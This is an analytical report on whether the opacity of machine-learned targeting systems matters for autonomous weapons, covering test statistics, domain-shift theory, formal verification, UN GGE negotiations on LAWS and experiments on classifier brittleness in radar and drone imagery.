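Policy papers use several words for what opaque systems lack. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. The two that matter most here are predictability and understandability. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats them as separate demands: a system should behave as people expect, and people should be able to understand why it does.

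A system can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. Suppose a network classifies vehicles at a floodlit gate and has made four mistakes in ten thousand passes. The guards can predict tonight's performance quite well, though they have no idea how the network classifies the vehicles. The F-22s are the opposite case, because people had written the software and could read any line of it, but its behavior still surprised them.

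A person about to launch a weapon mainly needs to predict what it will do, and understanding how it works is one way to do that. After an accident, understanding also helps investigators determine whether the fault will recur. The law is vague about both. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced the study, nobody had sufficiently clarified the role of predictability and understandability in complying with existing law.

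### Whether a good record is enough

Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. They rely on experience and trials instead. Plausible explanations have also done harm, as when surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. By the same reasoning, a commander should ask for evidence that a weapon hits the right targets. Choosing a less accurate weapon because people can understand how it selects targets could lead to more deaths.

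A record covers only the conditions in which it was made. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described this problem in models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to treat them less urgently would have removed the care that made it true. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed this. The team preferred models that they could read and correct, even if those models were somewhat less accurate.

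So the second premise oversimplifies by treating understanding and a track record as alternatives. A system's record is a guide to new conditions only if nothing that affects its decisions has changed, and it takes some understanding of the system to know what affects them. The rule for the ship's gun uses only distance, course and speed, so repainting the missile cannot affect the decision as long as the radar still measures those three correctly. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives a network three million numbers, any of which may affect the score, so an operator cannot say beforehand which changes are harmless.

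A less accurate weapon can be safer than a more accurate one if its operators know when it fails. Suppose one detector makes 30 errors in 1,000 trials, in no pattern that anyone can find, and another makes 70, all in heavy rain. A commander can avoid nearly all of the second detector's errors by using it only in dry weather, but has no similar way to avoid the first detector's errors. The second detector need not be rule-based, since tests might show that a neural network fails mainly in rain.

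A record of reliability can therefore substitute for an explanation of how a system works where conditions stay much the same, though even there a convincing record may take a great many trials. Such a record is a poor guide in war, because enemies deliberately change their vehicles and camouflage, and attackers often cannot find out whom they hit. The difference between learned systems and hand-written ones is thus one of degree, and its size depends on how much a model's performance falls when conditions change.

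### Errors that nobody is there to catch

Opacity would matter less if a person always checked the model's output before the weapon fired, just as security staff check a model's output in the *Practical Judgment* paper's example. Nobody does this for an AWS, and the paper adds that operators who do not know what mistakes a model makes cannot set limits to prevent them. For example, they can't know to forbid using the weapon after dark unless they know that the model makes mistakes in the dark.

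Simple arithmetic separates the effect of autonomy from that of opacity. If a model classifies *N* objects, gets a share *e* of them wrong in a way that would lead to an attack, and a human reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, the expected number of wrongful attacks is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). With 1,000 objects, an error rate of 1 per cent and a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors, the expected number is two, compared with ten without the reviewer. Removing this reviewer multiplies the expected number by five whatever the error rate, so the same increase would occur with a rule-based weapon. Opacity matters because it may raise *e* in conditions that nobody thought to avoid. The share *c* is not always high either, since reviewers may simply trust the machine.

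The paper's own remedy is good judgement before launch. By default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. The exception is when a commander faces more simultaneous threats than they can exercise judgement over and has no subordinate or deterministic system to share the work. Even then, the commander should tightly limit where and for how long the system operates. Operators should learn the small signs of what their systems are about to do, much as an animal handler does with an animal.

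There are two problems with this. First, "deterministic" is the wrong contrast, because a frozen network is deterministic too. The commander needs a system whose failures people can bound in advance. Second, a handler learns to read an animal by watching it, often for years, and so has a track record to rely on. The operator of a munition that flies out of radio range and then destroys itself has little chance to observe how it behaves. A commander with good judgement can keep such a weapon out of the wrong valley, but cannot intervene if it then mistakes a passing fire engine for a target.

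### Many copies of one flaw

Scharre is concerned with how much damage a failing weapon can do before anyone stops it. He compares weapons that attack radars, supposing that they all use the same sensor and targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. If the software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the missile can attack it only if it lies within the missile's narrow field of view during those minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

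Identical software adds to the danger, because a flaw in one weapon is probably present in every weapon of that type. If each of 100 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of making a certain mistake on a given day, independently of the others, then on average one of them makes it each day, and the chance that all 100 do is practically nil. If 100 munitions run the same software, and each day has a 1 per cent chance of bringing conditions in which it fails, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together about once every 100 days and none fail on the other days. Scharre fears that such a failure could cause mass killing of friendly troops, or an attack that escalates a crisis, even if the weapons fail less often than people do.

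He draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* first appeared in 1984. Perrow held that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of such systems interact in ways nobody anticipated and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before people can step in.

The standard example is the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated, a pressure-release valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the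 stuck one.

Perrow's theory covers any complex, tightly coupled system, whether or not it learned from data. Three Mile Island had no learned components, and the theory also applies to an air-defence network that runs entirely on written rules. A flaw in those rules spreads to every copy, just as a flaw in a trained network's weights does. Soldiers are not copies of one another, so the difference between people and software is close to a difference of kind. Learned software differs from written software in degree, because reviewers are less likely to find a flaw in a trained network beforehand. Developers could add variety by training several networks from different starting weights, but if none of the training photographs shows snow, all the networks may fail in it together.

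Perrow's theory also gives no accident rates. Under it, a weapon that fails once a week and one that fails once a century are both bound to fail eventually. Scharre accepts that people often cannot predict how frequent such accidents will be. Perrow's reasoning is a good reason to slow things down and leave people time to intervene, but it cannot show that one kind of software is more dangerous than another. Having people present does not guarantee that an accident will be prevented either, since the staff at Three Mile Island were in the control room throughout.

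### Soldiers as black boxes

Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, considers the demand for explainable AI alongside the limits of human deliberation. The comparison is awkward for critics of learned weapons because armies already send soldiers into battle whose decisions are also opaque. An officer cannot inspect a soldier's neurons, and when a soldier explains why he fired, he may have arrived at the reason afterwards.

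One reply is that officers can foresee many human mistakes because they are prone to them too. An officer who has stood guard at night knows that a tired sentry may take a shovel for a rifle. Networks make mistakes that would not occur to a person. In an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), which Scharre cites, networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Scharre thinks the strangeness of such errors is a bigger problem than their number, because it makes the next one hard to guess. That is plausible, but it depends on how well people predict each kind of error, which an experiment could test.

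In some ways the machine is easier to study than a soldier, whose exact circumstances nobody can recreate. Engineers can run a frozen model on a million images, then replay the image that led to an accident with parts of it covered up.

Another reply is that soldiers, unlike weapons, can be held responsible. A soldier can refuse an order, and a court can punish one who commits a crime. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles, Cools and Maathuis (2024) report that how much trust an autonomous weapon needs depends on whether people see it as a tool or a moral agent. A tool needs only to be reliable and predictable, while a moral agent would have to meet a higher standard. The law treats a weapon as a tool and holds its users responsible. Soldiers and weapons therefore differ in kind, but the difference has nothing to do with opacity, since a gun whose workings are fully understood can't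 be held responsible either. How well commanders can foresee errors differs by degree between soldiers and neural networks, and nobody can say by how much without measuring both.

### The claim that autonomy would spare civilians

Others besides Russia expect autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of attacks. The United States submitted a working paper to the GGE in 2018 on the technology's humanitarian benefits, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that calls for a ban were premature. Older weapons set a low standard. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child heavy enough to set it off, and an unguided shell hits whatever is where it lands. A munition with a camera and a good classifier might abort its attack on a launcher if a bus pulled up beside it. It also has no life to protect, so it need not fire first in self-defence.

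If that is right, it weakens the opacity argument, because the rule on precautions requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm. A commander choosing between a barrage of shells and an opaque munition that kills fewer bystanders might have a duty to choose the munition.

Much depends on what the munition replaces. Better recognition comes from the sensor and the model, so an army could have most of that benefit while keeping a person to approve each strike. Scharre's standard comparison is between an autonomous weapon and a version in which a human authorises every attack. Autonomy then needs other advantages to justify it, such as working when the enemy jams the radio or when there is no time to ask for approval. The number of attacks also matters. If a new weapon halves the civilian harm per strike but is so cheap and safe for its users that they strike three times as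 often, total harm rises by half.

Greater accuracy on average also does not answer the worry about rare failures on a large scale. This objection leaves no difference in kind between learned weapons and others, only rates of harm to compare, and nobody has published those rates for most of these weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, treats whether autonomous weapons can operate effectively as one of the questions the ethical debate depends on. Scharre, in *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), asked whether autonomous weapons would make war more humane or lead to more accidents, and said the constant change in the technology made this hard to answer.

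Philosophers can identify the quantities that would decide whether the opacity of learned systems matters for weapons, but somebody still has to measure how far a model's accuracy drops in smoke or snow, how many of its errors a human reviewer would have stopped, and how often a soldier or an older weapon would have struck the wrong target in the same place.

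## What testing can establish before a weapon is used

An army can estimate how often a weapon picks the wrong target by testing it many times and counting the errors. A short calculation shows how uncertain this estimate is if the trials are independent of each other and resemble the fighting ahead, but both conditions tend to fail in war.

### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability *p* of failing in any one trial, and completes *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make this probability less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the largest value of *p* not ruled out, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

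After 60 firings without a failure, the upper bound on a weapon's failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/60, or 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if one of them fails. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a weapon with a true failure rate of one in a thousand or worse would get through 3,000 trials without a failure at most about one time in twenty.

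Even a failure rate of one in a thousand also makes false alarms likely when a weapon examines many objects. A munition that surveys 2,000 harmless vehicles, with a one in a thousand chance of mistaking each for a target, has an 86 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. To have about one false alarm in every hundred such flights, it would need an error rate of one in 200,000 per vehicle. Confirming that rate would take 600,000 trials without a false alarm.

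Tests this large are easier to run on learned models. No army can afford to fire thousands of missiles in tests, but an engineer can run a frozen classifier on 600,000 stored images at little cost. However, this tests only the classifier, not the camera, the airframe or the effects of vibration or a dirty lens.

Developers who find a failure usually retrain the network, and the old version's trials without failures provide little evidence about the new one. If developers keep using the same test images to choose between versions, they will tend to pick one that happens to do well on those images, so they need new images to get an unbiased measure of its performance.

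### Why both conditions fail in war

Trials are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Tests on video frames rarely meet this condition. A test set of 3,000 images might consist of 30 vehicles with 100 frames of each, and a network that recognises a lorry in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between errors on frames of the same vehicle. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 images provide about as much information as 59 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

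The trials must also be representative, with the same mix of conditions as the weapon's actual use. A test range has a limited stock of vehicles, and its staff can wait for the weather to clear. An enemy will hide or disguise its launchers once the first strikes reveal what the weapon attacks. Using the weapon therefore changes the conditions in which it operates, so testers cannot sample those conditions in advance.

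When engineers have too few trials, they often interpolate between the results. For example, a bridge that carries 10 tonnes and 30 tonnes will also carry 20. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) argues that this reasoning is much less safe with learned models, because their performance can fall off a "cliff" after a seemingly incidental change, while their outputs remain just as confident. A classifier that passes its tests in clear weather and in light snow might still fail in slightly heavier snow.

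Jensen and colleagues do not treat this as a fault of machine learning alone, noting that some changes make a task harder for any system. They therefore regard a system as robust only relative to other systems. A fair test of the critics' claim would put a learned system and a rule-based one through the same change of conditions and compare how much the performance of each fell.

### A ceiling on errors in a new setting

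Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, worked out how much a test in one setting can guarantee about another. Their result applies to models that choose between two labels, such as "launcher" and "not a launcher". With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

ε_use(*h*) ≤ ε_test(*h*) + *D* + λ

The left side is the error rate of model *h* in use, and ε_test(*h*) is its error rate in the test setting. *D* measures how different the two settings are, and λ (lambda) measures how well any single model could do in both.

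*D* measures how differently two models can behave in the test setting and the setting of use. Any two models that the developers could have obtained with the same kind of network will disagree about some share of the images from each setting, and *D* is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. If two of the models disagree about 2 per cent of summer photographs (the test setting) and 30 per cent of winter ones (the setting of use), *D* is at least 28 percentage points. λ is the lowest sum of error rates in the two settings that any single model achieves.

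The proof compares *h* with that best model, *h**. In use, *h* can be wrong only if *h** is wrong too or the two models disagree, so its error rate is at most the error rate of *h** plus their rate of disagreement. That rate of disagreement is at most *D* higher than in the test setting. In the test setting, the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these bounds gives the right side of the formula.

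With a test error of 3 per cent, a *D* of 28 points and a λ of 4 per cent, the ceiling on error in use is 35 per cent, though the actual error could still be 3 per cent. For a large network, the ceiling may be too high to be useful. Such networks can represent so many decision rules that some pair will probably agree on nearly every test image and disagree on most of the new ones, which puts *D* close to 100 points. The theorem therefore shows that a low test error guarantees little about error in use unless somebody also knows *D* and λ, but it does not show that learned weapons will fail in new places.

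Nobody can measure *D* or λ before seeing the battlefield, because estimating *D* requires images from the place and time of use, and estimating λ also requires correct labels for those images. Reconnaissance flights over the valley on the previous day would help, but the enemy may bring in different vehicles overnight. More photographs do not always reduce λ. If the same model of grey lorry carries rockets in one war and grain in the next, no classifier that relies on appearance can classify it correctly in both.

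The same theorem covers rule-based systems. For the family of guns that engineers could build by choosing different thresholds for distance, course and speed, *D* depends only on how those three measurements vary between the two settings, so a change of paint or camouflage does not increase it. This advantage comes from the gun's small number of inputs. A neural network trained only on those measurements would share much of it, but hand-written software that analysed camera images would not.

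### When one vehicle in a hundred is a tank

In the earlier rocket launcher example, most alarms were false because targets were rare. A drop in performance makes this problem much worse. If 100 of the 10,000 vehicles on a road are tanks, a detector that flags 95 per cent of the tanks (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 per cent of the other vehicles (its specificity) raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms are correct.

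If dust in the air then lowers the specificity to 85 per cent, the detector still finds 95 tanks but raises 1,485 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are tanks drops to about 6 per cent. Overall accuracy falls from 95 to about 85 per cent, which might look tolerable in a test report, but the detector would attack three times as many civilian vehicles as before.

For nine in ten of its alarms to be correct, the detector could mistake no more than about one in 940 other vehicles for tanks. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this would take some 2,800 trials with vehicles other than tanks, all without a false alarm, and the testers would have to run them in dust if the army expects dust. A detector that only just met the requirement would pass this test about one time in twenty, so developers would need a considerably better one to have a good chance of passing.

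### What engineers can prove about written rules

The ship-defence gun described earlier has three conditions, each either true or false. An engineer can check all eight combinations, including values just above and just below each threshold.

Formal verification can establish some properties without testing. It means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. The gun fires only if all its conditions hold, and one of them is a measured speed of at least 200 metres per second, so it never fires at an object whose measured speed is lower. Because the proof covers even situations that no one has tested or imagined, it doesn't depend on a representative sample and gives more assurance than any number of successful trials could.

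However, thirty independent yes-or-no conditions produce more than a billion combinations. Proofs avoid listing every combination, but they take a great deal of labour. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system matched its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. The F-35's software was more than two thousand times as long.

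A proof about the gun also applies to the speed stored in the computer's memory, which may differ from the aircraft's actual speed. If the radar wrongly measures a helicopter's speed as 250 metres per second, the gun may fire at it without violating the proven property. A proof does not show that the specification is good, either. Even if engineers verified that the gun follows its rules, it would still shoot at the friendly jet that meets all three conditions.

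Proofs about neural networks are possible too. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 internal units and five inputs, all distances, angles or speeds. Because these inputs had a clear physical meaning, the researchers could state what the network should do when, for example, another aircraft was far away and much slower. With camera images, nobody can write down which arrangements of three million pixel values show a rocket launcher, so engineers cannot state correct recognition as a property to prove.

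Testers can verify the hand-written rules around a weapon's machine-learned component. For a munition with a camera, they might prove that it disarms itself after 20 minutes, or that it never dives at a point outside a given area, whatever score the classifier produces. If its navigation works, this limits who is at risk. The safety of people inside the area still depends on the classifier, whose reliability testers can only estimate statistically.

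### Who has to test and review weapons

The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires developers to check that the software of an autonomous weapon meets its specification and to test the weapon in realistic conditions. The weapon should work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further instructions. After changing the software, developers must test again to make sure critical safety features still work.

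Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised defences that protect ships or bases from sudden attacks.

These standards are demanding, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so officials have to decide how much evidence is enough. The requirement about adaptive adversaries is the hardest to satisfy, because testers can try only the countermeasures they think of.

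Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Each state carries out this legal review itself, and the protocol creates no outside body to check the result. Several countries with large armed forces, including the United States and Türkiye, are not parties. Ukraine told the GGE that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none.

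Retraining makes it harder to decide when a weapon needs one of these reviews. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft called for states to review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The United Kingdom wanted "material" instead of "significant", which it considered more familiar to legal reviewers. The United States said in September 2026 that it could not accept the corresponding clause of the revised report. Under either wording, an engineer who has retrained a network has to test it to find out whether the change was significant, whereas one who changes a line of written code can often say which functions it affects. With retraining, much of the work therefore has to be done before anyone can decide whether a review is necessary.

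### Four words in paragraph 39(c)

The July 2026 draft of the Group's final report went further than earlier drafts on testing. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation of LAWS. The ICRC wanted to keep this paragraph along with paragraph 32, which prohibited the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires.

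None of the four words has a settled meaning in law. A speaker from Nottingham University offered the Group technical definitions, recorded in a United Nations transcript:

- reliability is the probability that the system functions correctly;
- predictability is the ability to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions;
- traceability is the recording and reconstruction of its inputs, outputs and behaviour;
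- explainability is the ability to understand that behaviour.

Under these definitions, trials estimate reliability. Predictability covers only foreseeable conditions, whereas the greatest worry about learned models concerns conditions that nobody foresaw. The United Kingdom pointed out that technical specialists use "traceable" to mean that the data and decision logic behind an output can be reconstructed, not that an attack can be traced to a responsible officer. Traceability in this sense is close to explainability.

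Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that no one could guarantee it for any complex system, "human operator or otherwise". It asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably". Statistics support the objection, because no finite number of trials can reduce the upper bound on the failure rate to zero. Pakistan, which wanted to keep the paragraph, agreed that absolute predictability was unattainable but said that people could not anticipate a weapon's effects without some predictability. Switzerland asked how an attacker could assess collateral damage without it.

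A qualifier such as "adequately" doesn't specify how much predictability is enough. One state might consider a weapon adequately predictable after 60 trials without a failure, and another only after 3,000. Australia came closest to a standard when it said that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that the law requires. That standard would vary with the attack, because a commander targeting a warship in open water needs less information than one targeting a lorry near a market.

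The United States preferred to delete 39(c), but was willing to work on the concepts if the text tied them more clearly to compliance with IHL. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standards the terms, particularly "traceable", set. Ireland, Austria, Panama, Belgium and Peru opposed removing the paragraph. By then the Chair had taken "explainable" out of his revised draft of 3 September. Chile, Pakistan and Stop Killer Robots were among those who regretted that change.

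All four terms had been removed by the time the Group adopted its report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weaker text to certain states, including Russia and the United States, and notes that references to design and development were also removed. The report keeps the more general requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, which a state could claim to meet on the basis of almost any test programme.

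The deletion may not be final, since the Group now has two years to develop an instrument. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, after the Review Conference, the ICRC contrasted unpredictable autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Anews reports that the ICRC is asking for a treaty banning the unpredictable weapons. To write such a ban, negotiators would have to explain how a reviewer recognises an unpredictable weapon, and they would probably need some of the deleted terms.

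### Changes after the weapon is switched on

A weapon that keeps learning in use poses a more basic problem for testing, because its weights can change after the tests end. Even after three thousand trials without a failure, the 3/*n* rule bounds the failure rate only for the weights as they were when testing ended. It gives no bound for weights that change during a mission.

The December 2025 draft dealt with this in a clause on human control, under which states were to ensure that a LAWS cannot significantly modify its mission parameters "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning". A United Nations transcript of a statement Türkiye made a few hours before the adoption indicates that a clause on mission parameters was still in the text as paragraph 36(d). Türkiye understood the clause not to rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection,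 within parameters that a person has already authorised.

The clause is weaker than a ban on learning in use. The draft does not define "mission parameters", but the term would naturally cover the types of target, the search area and the duration. A munition could keep all of these fixed and still update its classifier's weights. It would still be assigned to attack rocket launchers, but the range of objects it classified as rocket launchers could gradually change. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to keep an assurance that only a human can change a system's "target and mission parameters". That wording covers this case better, although a state could still argue that weights are not target parameters.

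The word "significantly" is also a problem, because a small change in weights can leave most scores unchanged but reverse a few, and nobody on the ground can measure the effect while the munition is in the air. It is much easier to verify that the weights were frozen before launch. Freezing them would also restrict armed forces little at present if Lundgren and Wood are right that a weapon that rewrote its own program would almost certainly fail military testing anyway.

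The clause does not cover retraining between missions if people carry it out, because that involves human intervention. Only the requirements for testing and review apply to such retraining. In the December draft, these were measures that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the Group to delete the reference to existing obligations so that the measures could become the basis for legal rules.

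### Who decides that a model is reliable enough

Early in 2026, a dispute between the US defence department and one of its suppliers raised this question in public. The department wanted Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, to allow it to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. (The other was mass surveillance of Americans.)

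Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the exception in a statement on 26 February, writing that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He added that the company had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let any company dictate the terms on which it makes operational decisions. The department later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

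Neither man gave an error rate or said what rate would be acceptable. They disagreed mainly about who should make the judgement, and each side has only some of the evidence for it. A developer knows how it trained a model and can measure how often the model fails in in-house tests. The armed forces know the missions, the sensors and the likely enemy, and only they can collect the images needed to estimate how far the battlefield differs from the test set. Amodei's verdict concerned general-purpose models, so it does not settle whether a small classifier trained only to recognise warships is reliable enough.

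Under Directive 3000.09, department officials decide whether to approve a weapon, and under IHL the people who plan and carry out an attack are responsible for it. No law requires the check that a supplier's refusal provides, and the department can avoid it by buying from another company. But the directive's review takes place largely inside the department that wants the weapon, and outsiders seldom see the test results. A supplier that knows of a fault in its model may be the only party outside government able to object before the weapon is used.

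## Experiments on models that meet conditions they were not trained on

Researchers can't test a weapon on a future battlefield, but they can imitate the move from a test range to a new setting. They train a model on images from one setting, then test it on held-out images from that setting and on images from a different one. When critics call learned models brittle, they mean that the second score is much lower than the first, but the drop can have more than one cause.

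### Unfamiliar images and difficult ones

A model's score can fall because the new images are unfamiliar to it, or because they are harder for any system, for example when the vehicles are smaller or half hidden. To separate these causes, researchers also need the score of a model trained on images from the new setting.

All of these measurements come from *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the Dutch research institute TNO, trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared drone images, taken mostly from heights of 40 to 120 metres. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more exactly, so it is not simply the share of targets found.

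The detector scored 63.3 on held-out images from its training sets, but 25.6 on an unfamiliar set filmed by drones flying at 5 to 20 metres. After the team added about 1,000 infrared images from these drones to the training data, the score on that set rose to 52.3. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for about 27 of the 38 lost points. The other 11 are probably due to harder images or the small number of low-altitude images in the training data.

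The simple comparison can also understate the loss. On another unfamiliar set, with a viewpoint much like that of the training images, the detector scored 50.8, which was 12.5 points lower than on the original images. But training on the new set raised the score there to 67.5, higher than on the original images. The new images were therefore easier, and unfamiliarity had lowered the score by nearly 17 points.

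Objects can look different from those in a model's training data because of the weather, the terrain or the sensor. Targets can also become rarer or more common, and an object's meaning can change, as when an army puts a civilian lorry to military use. Laboratory experiments mostly concern changes in appearance. Researchers can photograph a lorry in snow, but dataset labels seldom record what the lorry is used for.

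### Early experiments with photographs

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, although their ranking hardly changed. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of this drop to a subtle bias in how the team had selected the new images, which made the new test set harder. They estimated that less than 4 points of the drop remained unexplained.

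Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made a test set, ImageNet-C, by adding simulated damage to ImageNet photographs. It includes 15 kinds of damage, such as snow, fog, blur and sensor noise, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network, classifies about 76 per cent of the clean photographs correctly, but on average only about 39 per cent of the damaged ones.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of datasets that capture changes that occurred in the real world. One contains pictures of animals taken by automatic cameras. The scenery and the mix of species both differ from camera to camera. On a 100-point scale that gives rare and common species equal weight, a network scored 47 at cameras it had trained on and 31 at cameras in new places. Another dataset contains satellite images of buildings and land, with older images for training and later ones for testing. In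 Africa, the region where the network did worst, it classified 32 per cent of sites correctly, about 16 percentage points lower than when training and test conditions matched.

### When the model recognises the background

In 2018, Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that software that recognised cows in alpine pastures could miss them on a beach. Grass is a good clue that a photograph contains a cow in most cases, and ordinary training does not discourage a network from using it. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) called reliance on such clues shortcut learning.

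In an old story that nobody has traced to a documented experiment, a network seemed to have learned to find tanks but had really learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Radar research has a documented case involving MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Networks now identify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. In a single-author preprint, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of the surrounding ground. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

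A network can identify the target from the ground around it, because the training and test radar images share the same surroundings. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that this similarity also hides the fault, since a network that relies on the ground still passes the test.

Chinese researchers built a newer benchmark, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), partly to avoid this weakness. It contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from a city, a factory and a wood. Accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent on held-out images from the training scenes to 22.8 per cent in the new ones, compared with 2.5 per cent for random guessing.

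Shaya repeated the experiment with parts of each image blanked out. Networks given only the background scored 75.6 per cent in the familiar scenes and 6.9 per cent in the new ones. Networks given only a square around the vehicle scored 94.7 and 30.8 per cent. Removing the background raised the score in the new scenes by 8 points, which shows that it had been misleading the network, but most of the drop between familiar and new scenes remained. Some of that drop may still come from the background, because the vehicle typically filled only about a third of the square. Buildings and trees also partly hide the vehicles in the new scenes, which would make them harder for any system.

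The score of 96.8 per cent is probably too high as well, because radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. But the drop is far too large for this to be the main explanation.

Shortcuts also help explain why models with the same test score can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine which of many equally successful decision rules the network will learn. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting conditions. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and about 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. An army that retrains a classifier with the same data and method may therefore get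 the same score on its usual test but different performance in fog.

### Changes of angle, sensor and camouflage

A different sensor, resolution or viewing angle can considerably change the statistics of radar images, according to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). *ATRNet-STAR* tested ten models with one condition changed at a time, and how much their performance fell depended greatly on which condition changed.

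| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy of the ten models |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the radar's view | 43.1% |
| Type of scene | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 29.0% |

Calling a model "brittle" without naming the condition in which it fails therefore conveys little. A commander could reasonably use the best of these models with a new frequency band but not in a new type of scene.

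Shaya measured the effect of the radar's downward angle more closely, keeping the number of training images constant. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent when tested at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the test angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, 39 per cent when it differed by 30 degrees and 26 per cent when it differed by 45. A munition that circles and then dives may view the same vehicle from all of these angles within a minute.

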